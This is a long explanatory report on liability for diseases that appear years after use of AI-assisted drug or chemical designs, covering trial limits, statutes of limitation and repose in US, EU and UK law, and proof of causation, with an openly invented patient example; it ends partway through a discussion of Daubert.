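# Harm that surfaces years after AI-assisted scientific design: causation, time limits, liability and records

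## How a design made with AI reaches people, and why harm can take years to show

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) models to propose, rank or assess designs for drugs, proteins, chemicals, materials and devices. Some of the resulting products will reach large numbers of people, and a few may cause diseases that doctors recognise only decades after the products were sold, as asbestos did. A person who falls ill that late and wants compensation may find that the time limit for suing has passed, that nobody can show what caused the illness, or that the responsible firm has closed. AI-assisted design adds to these old problems because part of the explanation for a dangerous design may lie in a model that its developer retired long before anyone fell ill.

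In an invented example, a company uses an AI model to design a drug in 2027. The drug passes its tests and first goes on sale in 2033, and a patient takes it that year. In 2049 a doctor diagnoses the patient with cancer. The latency, meaning the time between exposure to a product and the appearance of the harm, is 16 years. The patient files a claim in court in 2050, 17 years after the sale and 23 years after the design.

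### What AI does in scientific design

In the simplest case, an AI model proposes candidate designs. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. A protein drug usually has to bind to its target to work, but binding doesn't show what else the molecule will do in a human body over fifteen years.

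Other models predict harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines, described several kinds in its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* (2025). Some use the amino-acid sequence of an antibody to estimate how likely it is to provoke an immune reaction. Others look for patterns in molecules that caused known adverse events, or search human proteins for unintended targets that the drug might bind to. A firm can use these predictions to discard a risky candidate before any animal or person receives it. But the models learn from recorded harms, and a cancer that appears 16 years after treatment will rarely be in the data with a confirmed cause. The FDA also noted that no comprehensive database of animal and human toxicity data existed.

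AI can also run much of a design-and-test cycle. *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes an OpenAI experiment in which the earlier model GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure for copying DNA. The scientists only carried out the changes and uploaded the results, which the model used to propose further changes. After several rounds, the procedure yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. The output was a laboratory method, but a drug company could search for a molecule in the same way, and the final design would then come from many rounds of machine proposals and human measurements.

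No AI-designed drug is on the US market yet. As of October 2026, none had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. In June, Du Ruopu (2026) was still asking in a Chinese pharmaceutical newspaper commentary which drug would be the first in the world. The nearest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, after trials in nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

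It is doubtful that even zasocitinib should be called AI-designed. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning, and the field has no agreed threshold for using the term. The pharmaphorum article does not mention AI. Someone who took the pill in 2027 and fell ill in the 2040s might never learn that a model was used to design it. The public knows even less about chemicals and materials because they can reach the market without clinical trials. An AI-designed one could already be on sale without any notice that AI was used.

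No court ruling has come to light on an injury that surfaced years after someone used an AI-designed product. The lawsuits against AI companies listed in *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026), an article from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, all concern chatbots. Two allege that a chatbot contributed to a death by suicide or to a teenager's death, and another alleges that OpenAI failed to alert police to threats on its platform before a mass shooting in British Columbia. None involves a physical product or a disease that takes years to appear.

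### The firms between the model and the patient

In the invented case, several organisations stand between the AI model and the patient. The model developer trains the model and gives others access to it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for drug discovery and other life-science research. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. The design company uses the model to choose a design, and may never make or sell anything. A contract laboratory makes test quantities or runs experiments for a fee. The manufacturer makes the product or sells it under its own name. The user takes the drug or works with the chemical.

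One firm can fill several of these roles, and large drug companies often do. For zasocitinib, the roles are partly separate because Nimbus discovered the drug and Takeda has applied to sell it.

The separation matters because, as NTI points out, each party understands only its own part. The developer knows the model's abilities, the researcher knows the aim of the work, and the laboratory knows the experiment it runs. In the invented case, the model developer might hold a log of what the design company typed in 2027. The design company would know why it preferred one candidate to two hundred others, the contract laboratory would have the raw measurements, the manufacturer would have the trial results, and the patient would have only the name on the box. A claim in 2050 may require someone to gather all of this from firms that had no reason to share it at the time and may since have merged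 or shut down.

### The legal terms

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. A claimant who sues over a dangerous product usually relies on negligence, strict product liability, or both. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. Under strict product liability, even a manufacturer that took reasonable care can be liable, but the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

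Under EU and UK law, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. US courts generally recognize three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where an individual item departs from its intended design; design defects, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous; and warning defects, where the label omits a risk that users needed to know about.

A late harm that originates in AI-assisted design would normally be treated as a defect in the design or the warning. In the invented case, the manufacturer could make every pill exactly to specification and every pill would still carry the same danger, so inspecting batches at the factory would not reveal it. Many US courts are reluctant to find the design of a prescription drug defective, reasoning that some useful drugs cannot be made completely safe. Claimants there tend to argue about the warning instead,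 and that argument depends on what the manufacturer knew or could have known about the risk when it sold the drug.

### Why tests miss late harm

What a manufacturer could have known in 2033 depends heavily on its trials, which are small and short compared with the drug's later use. Phase 3 trials, the last before a company applies for approval, enrol 300 to 3,000 patients, according to FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI. Most of the pivotal trials on which the FDA bases its approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the MDedge medical news report *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

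A drug trial with no cases of a certain harm still leaves some risk open, and the more people it includes, the smaller the risk it leaves open. If n people take the drug and the true rate of the harm is p, the chance that none suffers it is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. By convention, statisticians treat a rate as compatible with the result unless it would give the result less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest compatible rate is about 3/n.

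If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 people could suffer the harm if a million later took the drug. With 1,000 patients, the limit is about 1 in 333. A trial that size has a 37% chance of producing no cases of a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000. Zasocitinib's nearly 3,000 patients are a fairly large group by industry standards, but a harm at about that rate could still have gone undetected. If the total includes people who took a placebo or a rival drug, the undetected rate could be higher.

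The 3/n rule covers only harm that would have appeared during follow-up. If a trial follows 3,000 people for six months, a cancer with a latency of 16 years will produce no cases, whether it eventually affects one patient in 1,000 or one in ten, so the trial sets no limit on the late risk.

The gene therapy elivaldogene autotemcel, sold as Skysona, shows how long harm can take to appear. It treats a rare and often fatal brain disease in boys by adding a working gene to their blood stem cells. The FDA approved it in 2022. In 2024 the doctors running its trials reported that seven of 67 treated boys had developed a blood cancer. The cancers appeared between 14 and 92 months after treatment, so a six-month trial would have recorded none of them. In most of the seven boys, the therapy had inserted its DNA near a gene linked to leukaemia.

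Harm from older products has taken far longer to appear. Mesothelioma, the cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that US doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s to try to prevent miscarriage, harmed the next generation. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in young women, most of them in their late teens. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken a drug of this type while pregnant, but none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had.

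Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, which is right at the limit that 3,000 clean patients would leave. Even that overstates what a trial could have done, because a trial of any size that followed only the mothers would have missed their daughters' cancer. (The lawsuits over DES later led some US courts to share liability among its many producers.)

The harm from DES came to light because the cancer was so rare in young women that eight cases looked strange. The patient in the invented case may have a common cancer, which thousands of people who never took the drug also develop every year. Scientists then have to find out whether the disease is more frequent among people who took the drug than among people who did not, and a handful of cases is too few to show this. They call the ratio of the two rates the relative risk.

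### How often safety problems emerge after approval

Safety problems after approval are common in drugs of every origin. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics...* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. Of the 123 events, three were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The 32% is therefore the share of drugs with newly recognised risks, some of them modest, and does not measure how many patients were harmed.

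The first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, but the study counted only events that regulators had noticed by February 2017. It would have missed a cancer that takes 20 years to appear, whichever drug in the sample caused it. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. In that research, half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction.

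Biologics, which are drugs made from living cells or their products and include antibodies, had safety events at nearly twice the rate of other drugs in Downing and colleagues' analysis. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit, had them at 2.2 times the rate of the rest. Among cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 of 52 later had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for AI-designed drugs, since none has been on sale. But many of the proteins and antibodies that AI models now propose would count as biologics, so the higher rate for that class is a more sensible starting point for them than the 32% average.

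### Fewer animal tests, and what that does to long-term data

Animal studies are the other main source of evidence about late harm before a product is sold, and the FDA is reducing them. In its 2025 *Roadmap* the agency planned to replace many of them with computer models, including AI, and with tests on human cells and miniature organs. It began with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of protein drugs, and aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes draft guidance, issued by April 2026, under which many antibodies no longer need a six-month study in monkeys if the company has a three-month study and a broader assessment of the evidence. By then the agency had also allowed such an assessment to replace carcinogenicity studies in more cases. These studies look for cancer in animals and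 use more than 1,000 animals per product. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) changed "animal tests" to "nonclinical tests" throughout its drug regulations, without banning animal studies or altering the standard of evidence.

The agency has good reasons. Animal tests often predict human reactions poorly, and the FDA's main example is the antibody TGN1412, which caused no visible harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006 it caused a life-threatening immune reaction within minutes in all six volunteers who received it. A six-month monkey study also can't test for a cancer that takes 16 years to appear, so the patient in the invented case loses little if the company skips the study.

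Losing the carcinogenicity study is more serious. Companies normally dose rats and mice for about two years, most of the animals' lives, and this is often the only experiment before sale that looks directly for cancer. The FDA's substitute draws on several kinds of evidence, such as shorter studies, cell tests and computational models. This may well be enough for a drug that resembles older ones, but there is less past experience to weigh for a molecule unlike any before it, which is what companies hope AI will find. A company might also pick its candidate with a toxicity model and then use a similar model to justify leaving out the animal study, so both checks could miss the same problem.

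The FDA reported in 2026 that validated alternatives exist for skin sensitisation and for impurities that damage DNA, but not for chronic toxicity or for developmental toxicity, the harm a drug does to a child in the womb. Slow diseases and a case like DES would fall into those last two categories.

In its 2025 plan, the FDA said it intended to track how often toxicities were first found in humans or only after a drug was on sale, which would help show whether late harm was being missed in earlier testing. A year later, tracking systems were still on the agency's list of next steps, and it described them as a way to measure changes in animal use.

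## When the right to sue expires

The patient in the invented case files a claim in 2050. Before a court considers whether the drug caused the cancer, the manufacturer can argue that the claim comes too late. It may have two time limits to rely on.

A limitation period is a time limit for suing that usually starts when the victim knows, or should know, of the harm and its cause. It encourages people to sue while witnesses still remember what happened. A court may pause it for a child or for someone who lacks mental capacity. A repose period runs from something the defendant did, such as selling the product, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. It is called the expiry period in EU law and the long-stop in UK law. US courts generally refuse to pause it, because its purpose is to free the defendant from liability after a fixed number of years. If a disease develops slowly, the victim can therefore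 lose the right to sue before falling ill.

### How the limitation period came to wait for the disease

Older limitation rules caused the same trouble, because many courts started the clock at the injury, and when the harm came from a dust or a drug, they treated the exposure as the injury. The US Supreme Court moved away from this in Urie v. Thompson (1949). Urie had worked as a fireman on steam locomotives for about thirty years, breathing silica dust from the sand that the engines spread on the rails for grip. In 1940 he became too ill to work and learned that he had silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. He sued in 1941 under a federal law that gave railway workers three years to sue.

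The railroad argued that Urie must have had the disease, without knowing it, for more than three years. Alternatively, it said, each breath of dust was a separate wrong, and he could recover only for the most recent ones. The Court rejected both arguments. Under the first, Urie would have lost his claim while he was, through no fault of his own, unaware of it. It held that the claim arose only when the accumulated effects of the dust appeared. Lawyers call this the discovery rule, and most US states now have some version of it.

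The versions differ in what the victim has to discover. New York gives people harmed by toxic substances three years from the discovery of the injury, with limited extra time if scientists identify the cause later. Under the federal rule for hazardous waste, the time limit starts when the victim knows, or should know, that the substance caused the injury. Under the new EU rule, the victim must also be able to identify a liable firm before the time limit starts. For the patient in the invented case, New York's three years would start with the diagnosis in 2049. The other two time limits might not start until a study linked the cancer to the drug, which could be years later.

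### CTS v. Waldburger

The discovery rule does not help a claimant whose repose period has already ended. CTS Corporation stored toxic solvents, including trichloroethylene, at its electroplating plant in Asheville, North Carolina, and sold the site in 1987. The later owners and their neighbours discovered in 2009 that the land was contaminated, and they sued in 2011, according to Willamette Law Online's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014). North Carolina barred suits brought more than ten years after the defendant's last act. That act was the sale, so the right to sue had ended in 1997, twelve years before the landowners knew of the contamination.

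They relied on a federal statute, whose history Barclay (2015) traces in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, a comment in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. In 1980 Congress passed the main US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, known as CERCLA or Superfund, and ordered a study of whether state law gave victims a fair chance of compensation. The study group reported in 1982 that diseases caused by such waste could take thirty years or more to appear. It recommended that states adopt the discovery rule and repeal their statutes of repose. In 1986 Congress acted on the report. If a state's limitation period for such a claim started before the victim knew or should have known the cause, federal law would move the start to that later date.

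The trial court dismissed the case because Congress had written "statute of limitations" throughout and had not mentioned repose. The appeals court revived it by two votes to one, finding the wording ambiguous and noting that the 1982 report had treated repose periods as an equal concern. In June 2014 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two.

Justice Kennedy's opinion rested mostly on the statute's wording. The study group had made a separate recommendation for each kind of statute, so Congress knew the difference when it chose one term. The 1986 amendment referred to a single "applicable limitations period", which would be an odd way to cover two periods with different purposes. It also allowed extra time for children and people without legal capacity, as limitation periods commonly do but repose periods don't. Kennedy added that a limitation period presupposes an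 existing claim, whereas a repose period can prevent a claim from ever arising.

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, thought this distinction made little sense in context. She saw a repose period as a limitation period without a discovery rule, and she thought Congress could not solve the problem it had set out to solve while repose periods remained in force. She also warned that the ruling gave polluters a reason to hide a hazard until the period expired.

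Barclay considered the practical damage small, because only five states had a general repose statute that could apply to such claims, and North Carolina exempted groundwater contamination from its statute about three weeks after the judgment. But the exemption did not help the Marines and their families who were suing the federal government over contaminated drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a base in North Carolina. In Bryant v. United States (2014), a federal appeals court held that the exemption covered only future cases, because the expired repose period had given the defendant a right that the legislature could not take back.

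The courts then disagreed about whether the old period had covered disease claims. The Camp Lejeune court had found no exception in it for disease. In 2016 another federal appeals court, in Stahle v. CTS Corp., allowed a man with leukaemia to sue over solvents from the same Asheville plant, reasoning that the ten-year period had never applied to disease claims. Congress eventually created a new claim for the Camp Lejeune families in a 2022 act, with a two-year window for filing. This time it stated expressly that no other statute of limitations or repose would apply.

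### Repose periods for products

Some US states also have repose periods specifically for products. The table compares four of them with the federal act that covers small aircraft, and applies each one to a pill bought in 2033.

| Law | Length and starting event | Exception for slow disease | Last year to sue over the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years from first purchase, or 1 year after the end of the product's anticipated life if that is sooner | Asbestos; silicone breast implants, with a 25-year limit | 2043 at the latest |
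| Indiana | 10 years from delivery to the first user | Asbestos | 2043 |
| North Carolina | 12 years from first purchase | None in the statute, though courts kept disease claims out of an earlier version | 2045, unless courts do so again |
| Texas | 15 years from the defendant's sale | Any disease, if the exposure fell within the 15 years and noticeable symptoms did not | No fixed end |
| General Aviation Revitalization Act (1994) | 18 years from delivery of the aircraft to its first buyer | None | Does not apply |

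A patient who sues in 2050 would get past the repose period in Texas, but would probably fail in Indiana and certainly in Tennessee. The Tennessee period may end much earlier than 2043. According to Justia's *2019 Tennessee Code* (2019), the shorter of the two periods applies, and for a product that must carry an expiry date, state law takes that date as the end of its anticipated life. If the box bought in 2033 has a 2035 expiry date, the right to sue ends in 2036, thirteen years before the diagnosis. In Montgomery v. Wyeth (2009), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a woman who developed a lung disease years after taking a diet drug, and she lost.

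Tennessee's courts have refused to add exceptions to the statute. One woman received a hip implant in January 2009 and sued in 2020. She argued that such injuries often take "considerably longer than ten years to manifest", according to the Tennessee Court of Appeals record. She asked for one exception for latent disease and another for defendants who fraudulently conceal a defect. Day on Torts' *No exception to products liability statute of repose for latent disease* reports that the court refused to create either.

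An earlier claimant, Earl Adams, had attacked the existing exceptions as arbitrary. He worked as a sandblaster for thirty years and developed disease from silica, the dust that had harmed Urie. His last possible contact with the defendants' products was in 1991, doctors diagnosed cancer in 2010, and he sued in 2011. The repose period would not have applied if the dust had been asbestos. The Tennessee Court of Appeals decided his case in *Earl T. Adams v. Air Liquide America, L. P. et al* (2014) and, according to Day on Torts, upheld the statute.

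Legislators made exceptions to these time limits for asbestos and breast implants after many people had been hurt and had organised. For breast implants, Tennessee allows 25 years from implantation, as long as the patient sues within four years of learning of the injury, according to FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 29. Remedies and Special Proceedings § 29-28-103*. An unfamiliar molecule would get no such exception until it had hurt people, and by then it might be too late for the first of them to sue.

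A legislature can sometimes revive expired claims. Until 1986 New York started its limitation period at exposure, so women whose mothers had taken DES often lost their claims before doctors found the cancer. That year the state adopted the discovery rule and gave people one year to bring expired claims over DES, asbestos and three other named substances. Those claims had expired under a limitation period. A state may not be able to revive claims that expired under a repose period where courts hold that the end of the period gives defendants a vested right, as the Camp Lejeune court did.

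### The European limits and the right to a court

Until now, the EU's 1985 product liability directive has set a short limitation period and a strict repose period. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. The right to sue also expires ten years after the producer put the item into circulation, with no exception for diseases that develop slowly.

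The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, cast doubt on limits of this kind in Howald Moor v. Switzerland (2014). Hans Moor had handled asbestos as a mechanic in a Swiss factory until 1978. Doctors diagnosed mesothelioma in 2004, and he died the next year. Swiss courts dismissed the claims for compensation because the ten-year limit ran from his last exposure and had expired some sixteen years before the diagnosis. The European court found that Switzerland had violated the right of access to a court. It held that when science shows a person could not have known of the disease in time, the calculation of the time limit must take this into account. Switzerland later gave personal-injury victims a 20-year outer limit, which would still have been too short for Moor. In 2024 the European court ruled against Switzerland again, in a case about a man who had grown up near an asbestos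 factory.

In 2026 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether the ten-year limit in the 1985 directive was valid. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) summarises the case, LF v. Sanofi Pasteur. LF received a vaccine in France in March 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004. Medical examinations in 2008 found a muscle condition linked to leftover aluminium from the vaccine. In 2016 an official expert procedure concluded that nobody could establish that the vaccine had caused the illness. LF sued in 2020, seventeen years after the injection.

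The first French courts to hear the claims dismissed them as out of time. France's highest civil court then held that the three-year limitation period could not start until a progressive illness had stabilised, and sent the case to another court, which referred three questions to the Court of Justice. On 26 March 2026, the Court of Justice rejected the stabilisation test. It held that the three years start when the claimant knows, or should know, the defect, the producer's identity and that damage linked to the product has definitively appeared, even if the damage later worsens.

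The Court also upheld the ten-year limit. It reasoned that injured people still have access to a court, because the limitation period starts only once they have the required knowledge, and they can stop the ten years from running by suing in time. That reasoning fits LF, who had symptoms within a year and a diagnosis within five. It fits Moor very badly, because someone who feels well for all ten years can't stop them by suing. Dilworth notes that Howald Moor had called the validity of such limits into question.

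The remaining answer may be more useful to late claimants. The directive does not prevent an injured person from bringing a fault-based claim under national law, provided that it rests on something other than the defect itself, such as keeping a product on sale despite known dangers or failing to watch for signs of harm. National law also sets the time limits for these claims. French law allows ten years from the date a bodily injury stabilises, with no outer limit. English law also has no outer limit for negligence claims over personal injury, so people can still sue over asbestos they breathed in the 1960s. In both countries the patient in the invented case could still sue in 2050 for carelessness, but would have to prove it from evidence of what the firms knew or ignored decades earlier.

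### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old directive. The right to sue over a chemical put on the market in November 2026 therefore expires after ten years, even if its effects take twenty to appear.

Two time limits apply to claims over newer products. Under Article 16, the claimant has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of an operator that can be liable. Under Article 17, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product was put on the market, or after 25 years if the victim could not sue within those ten years because a personal injury was slow to appear.

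For the pill sold in 2033, the ten years end in 2043, while the patient is still healthy. The exception moves the deadline to 2058. The patient learns of the cancer in 2049 and sues in 2050, within both the three-year period and the extended deadline, and can then use the directive's rules easing the proof of defect and causation. If scientists did not connect the cancer with the drug until 2060, the patient would have no claim under the directive, even though the three-year period would never have started.

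The time limit starts from a date specific to the item that caused the damage, so on an ordinary reading it runs separately for each pill. Someone who took the drug from 2033 to 2040 could sue over the last pills until 2065, but would have to show that those pills contributed to the disease.

Whether 25 years is enough depends on the disease. It would easily cover the blood cancers that followed the gene therapy Skysona. It would cover most of the DES daughters who developed cancer in their late teens, none of whom could have sued within ten years of their mothers' prescriptions. Many people with mesothelioma would still be too late, as Hans Moor would have been.

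There is also a gap for people whose disease appears early but whose doctors take a long time to identify its cause. Article 17 refers to the latency of an injury. If the patient had developed cancer in 2040 and a study had identified the drug as the cause only in 2048, the manufacturer could argue that the injury was not latent and that the right to sue had ended in 2043. The patient would answer that an injury with an unknown cause is latent for the purposes of a lawsuit. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

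### What the UK and US proposals would change

Britain kept the old European rule when it left the EU. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a strict liability claim expires ten years after the product is supplied, so the British patient's claim would end in 2043. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) whether latent harm needed a longer period. On 8 October 2026 it opened a public consultation on a provisional plan, set out on its *Product liability* page, to extend the period to 25 years in cases of latent harm. That would give the British patient until 2058 as well. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then still have to legislate.

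In the United States, a pending bill would create a federal claim with no repose period. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced, would let people sue the developers of AI systems and, in some cases, the businesses that use them. Section 303 gives claimants four years from when they discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For the patient, that period would end in 2053 at the earliest. The act would also apply to conduct before its enactment, so it would cover a design from 2027 even if it passed in 2035. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

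The bill does not mention state repose periods or change the timing of state claims, and section 304 displaces state law only where the two conflict. A patient who sues the drug's manufacturer under Tennessee law would therefore still face Tennessee's limit. The new federal claim should not be subject to that limit, because a ten-year cut-off from the sale would contradict a four-year period that starts at discovery. After Waldburger, though, a defendant would surely argue that Congress had again dealt with limitation and left repose alone. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence like the one it wrote in the 2022 Camp Lejeune act.

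### When the clock starts for a firm that sold nothing

The design company in the invented case finished its work in 2027 and never sold a pill. Depending on the law, its repose period could start in 2027 or 2033, or not at all.

A general rule like North Carolina's runs from the defendant's last act, so the ten years would start when the design was handed over and end in 2037, four years after the drug went on sale and twelve years before the diagnosis. Tennessee's product statute counts designers as manufacturers and starts with the first purchase, so the design company would be protected from suit at the same time as the firm that sold the drug. Texas counts from the defendant's own sale. A design company that has sold nothing has no such date and may fall outside the provision, which would leave only the ordinary limitation period and its discovery rule. It could then be exposed for longer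 than the manufacturer, despite being furthest from the patient.

Under the new EU directive, a firm that develops a product can count as a manufacturer, but it is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market. If it were liable for some other reason, the relevant date would be when the pill was marketed in 2033, not when it was designed.

Because the directive treats software as a product, a claimant might argue that the AI model itself was defective. The 25 years would then run from the date the model went on the market. For a model first released in 2027, they would end in 2052, six years before the deadline for the pill. The claim in 2050 would still be in time, but by only about two years. Whether a model developer can be liable at all for a molecule that its customer chose is a separate and harder question.

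Suing one firm may or may not protect the claim against another. The directive's repose period stops when the victim starts proceedings against "an economic operator" that can be liable. If the patient sues the manufacturer in 2050 and learns about the model developer's role from documents disclosed in 2059, a court could read those words as keeping the claim against the developer alive, or it could decide that each firm has its own deadline.

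### Products that change after sale

Unlike a pill, an implant with software or a laboratory instrument might change after it leaves the factory. Under the directive, the repose period for a substantially modified product starts again when someone makes the modified version available. If no safety law sets a threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or alters or increases an existing one. Suppose a firm sells an AI-designed implant in 2033 and, in 2041, a software update changes how it releases a drug into the body. If the update is a substantial modification, the ordinary period runs to 2051 and the period for latent injury to 2066.

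The outcome is less clear when the old part causes the harm. A company that modifies someone else's product is not liable for defects in parts it left alone. But Article 17 attaches the new date to the whole product, so another firm's work might reopen the original manufacturer's liability for a flaw from 2033. US aviation law avoids this problem because replacing a part of an old aircraft starts a new 18-year period for the new part only.

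The Law Commission proposes a similar restart in the UK, but only for modifications by a producer. It had already asked whether frequently updated products cause difficulties for the ten-year rule. If few individual updates count as substantial, a program could become very different from the version first sold while the original ten-year period kept running.

### Should late claims end at all?

Defenders of repose periods usually argue first that evidence deteriorates as documents go missing, memories fade and witnesses die. They add that a court trying a 30-year-old decision may judge it by later knowledge. They also argue that an insurer cannot sensibly price a risk without an end date, and that a business needs to be able to close its books at some point. The Law Commission lists insurers' ability to price the risks of new technology among the purposes of a good liability regime.

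Victims reply that a repose period takes away claims they have had no chance to bring. People whose injuries appear slowly lose rights that people injured quickly keep, however badly the defendant behaved. A chapter in Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), by a law firm that acts only for claimants, argues for a 25-year period in Britain. It adds that a strict cut-off weakens victims' position well before a judge applies it, because many potential members of a group claim are out of time before they speak to a lawyer, and the defendant can argue about dates without ever discussing the product.

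The incentive to conceal a danger is harder to assess. Barclay doubts that Ginsburg's fear is realistic, because a polluter cannot control when people fall ill, and suggests that legislatures would make exceptions for fraud if concealment became a serious problem. Even Richard Epstein, a law professor who supports repose periods on economic grounds, thought that proof of deliberate concealment should revive a claim. But the Tennessee court left that exception to the legislature. A manufacturer there with worrying data in year eight would have a legal reason to withhold it for two more years.

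The insurance argument is real but easy to overstate. At an interest rate of 4%, an insurer needs about £375,000 today to pay a £1 million claim in 25 years, against about £676,000 if the claim is paid in ten. Distant claims are cheaper to fund, although damages tend to rise over time. The serious problem is uncertainty. An insurer in 2033 can't know whether a new drug will harm ten people or ten thousand, and adding fifteen years to the limit gives more of those cases time to appear. A 25-year limit still gives the insurer an end date. England's negligence rule has none, and the long run of asbestos claims there shows how expensive that can become.

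Digital records weaken the evidence argument for time limits, at least for design defects. Unlike a dispute over a road accident, which depends heavily on what people remember seeing, a dispute over a molecule depends heavily on which model the design company used, what toxicity it predicted and why someone chose that candidate. A stored file can show this as well in 2050 as in 2028. The Chambers and Partners chapter makes the same point in response to concerns about stale claims.

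The files cover only the firms' side. They won't show how many pills the patient took, whether the patient smoked or what else the patient worked with. That kind of evidence still decays, and its loss usually hurts claimants more because they carry most of the burden of proof. The files also help only if somebody has kept them. A company that expects all claims to end after ten years has little reason to pay for storage after that, and some reason to delete the files. The repose period would then help create the shortage of evidence that its defenders use to justify it.

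## Proving that the product caused the disease

A patient who sues in time still has to prove that the drug caused the cancer. US courts split this into two questions. In *Ruffin v. BP Exploration & Production*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) defined general causation as whether a substance can cause a disease in the general population, and specific causation as whether it caused the disease in a particular person. A claimant who can't prove general causation loses before the court considers specific causation.

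### Whether the drug can cause the cancer

Nobody in 2049 can observe what a pill did to a patient's cells in 2033, so most of the evidence comes from comparing groups of people. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who took the drug and similar people who did not, and count the cases in each group. In a case-control study, they start with people who already have the cancer, choose comparable people without it, and find out who took the drug. The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains both designs to US judges.

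A cohort study gives the relative risk directly, but in a case-control study the researchers decide how many sick people to include, so they compare odds instead. Suppose 20 of 200 patients with the cancer took the drug, and 52 of 800 people without it did. The odds of having taken the drug are 20 to 180 among the patients and 52 to 748 among the others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.6, which is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare.

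Case-control studies suit diseases with a long latency because researchers can start with people who are already ill. The Boston doctors needed only eight patients to link DES to vaginal cancer. But researchers have to find out what people took decades earlier, and sick people may search their memories harder than healthy ones.

A relative risk above 1 can arise by chance, or because the drug's users differ from other people in a way that affects their risk. For instance, the illness that the drug treats might itself raise the risk of cancer.

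In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before treating such an association as cause and effect. They are the association's strength, its consistency across studies, whether the exposure is tied to one specific disease, whether the exposure came first, whether more exposure brings more disease, biological plausibility, coherence with what scientists know about the disease, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. Hill did not intend the list as a checklist, and the only strict requirement is that the exposure came before the disease.

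Several of the Bradford Hill criteria are hard to meet for an unfamiliar molecule. Consistency requires more than one study, and there may be only one group of users to examine. Plausibility and analogy depend on experience with similar substances. The main experiment would often be the animal carcinogenicity study, and a company that skips it in 2030 leaves both sides without evidence they might want in a 2050 lawsuit.

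### What a US judge will let the jury hear

Claimants need an expert to present this evidence, and a judge decides whether the jury hears the expert. In the leading case, Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), two boys with birth defects sued over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. The Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts. Judges may ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it.

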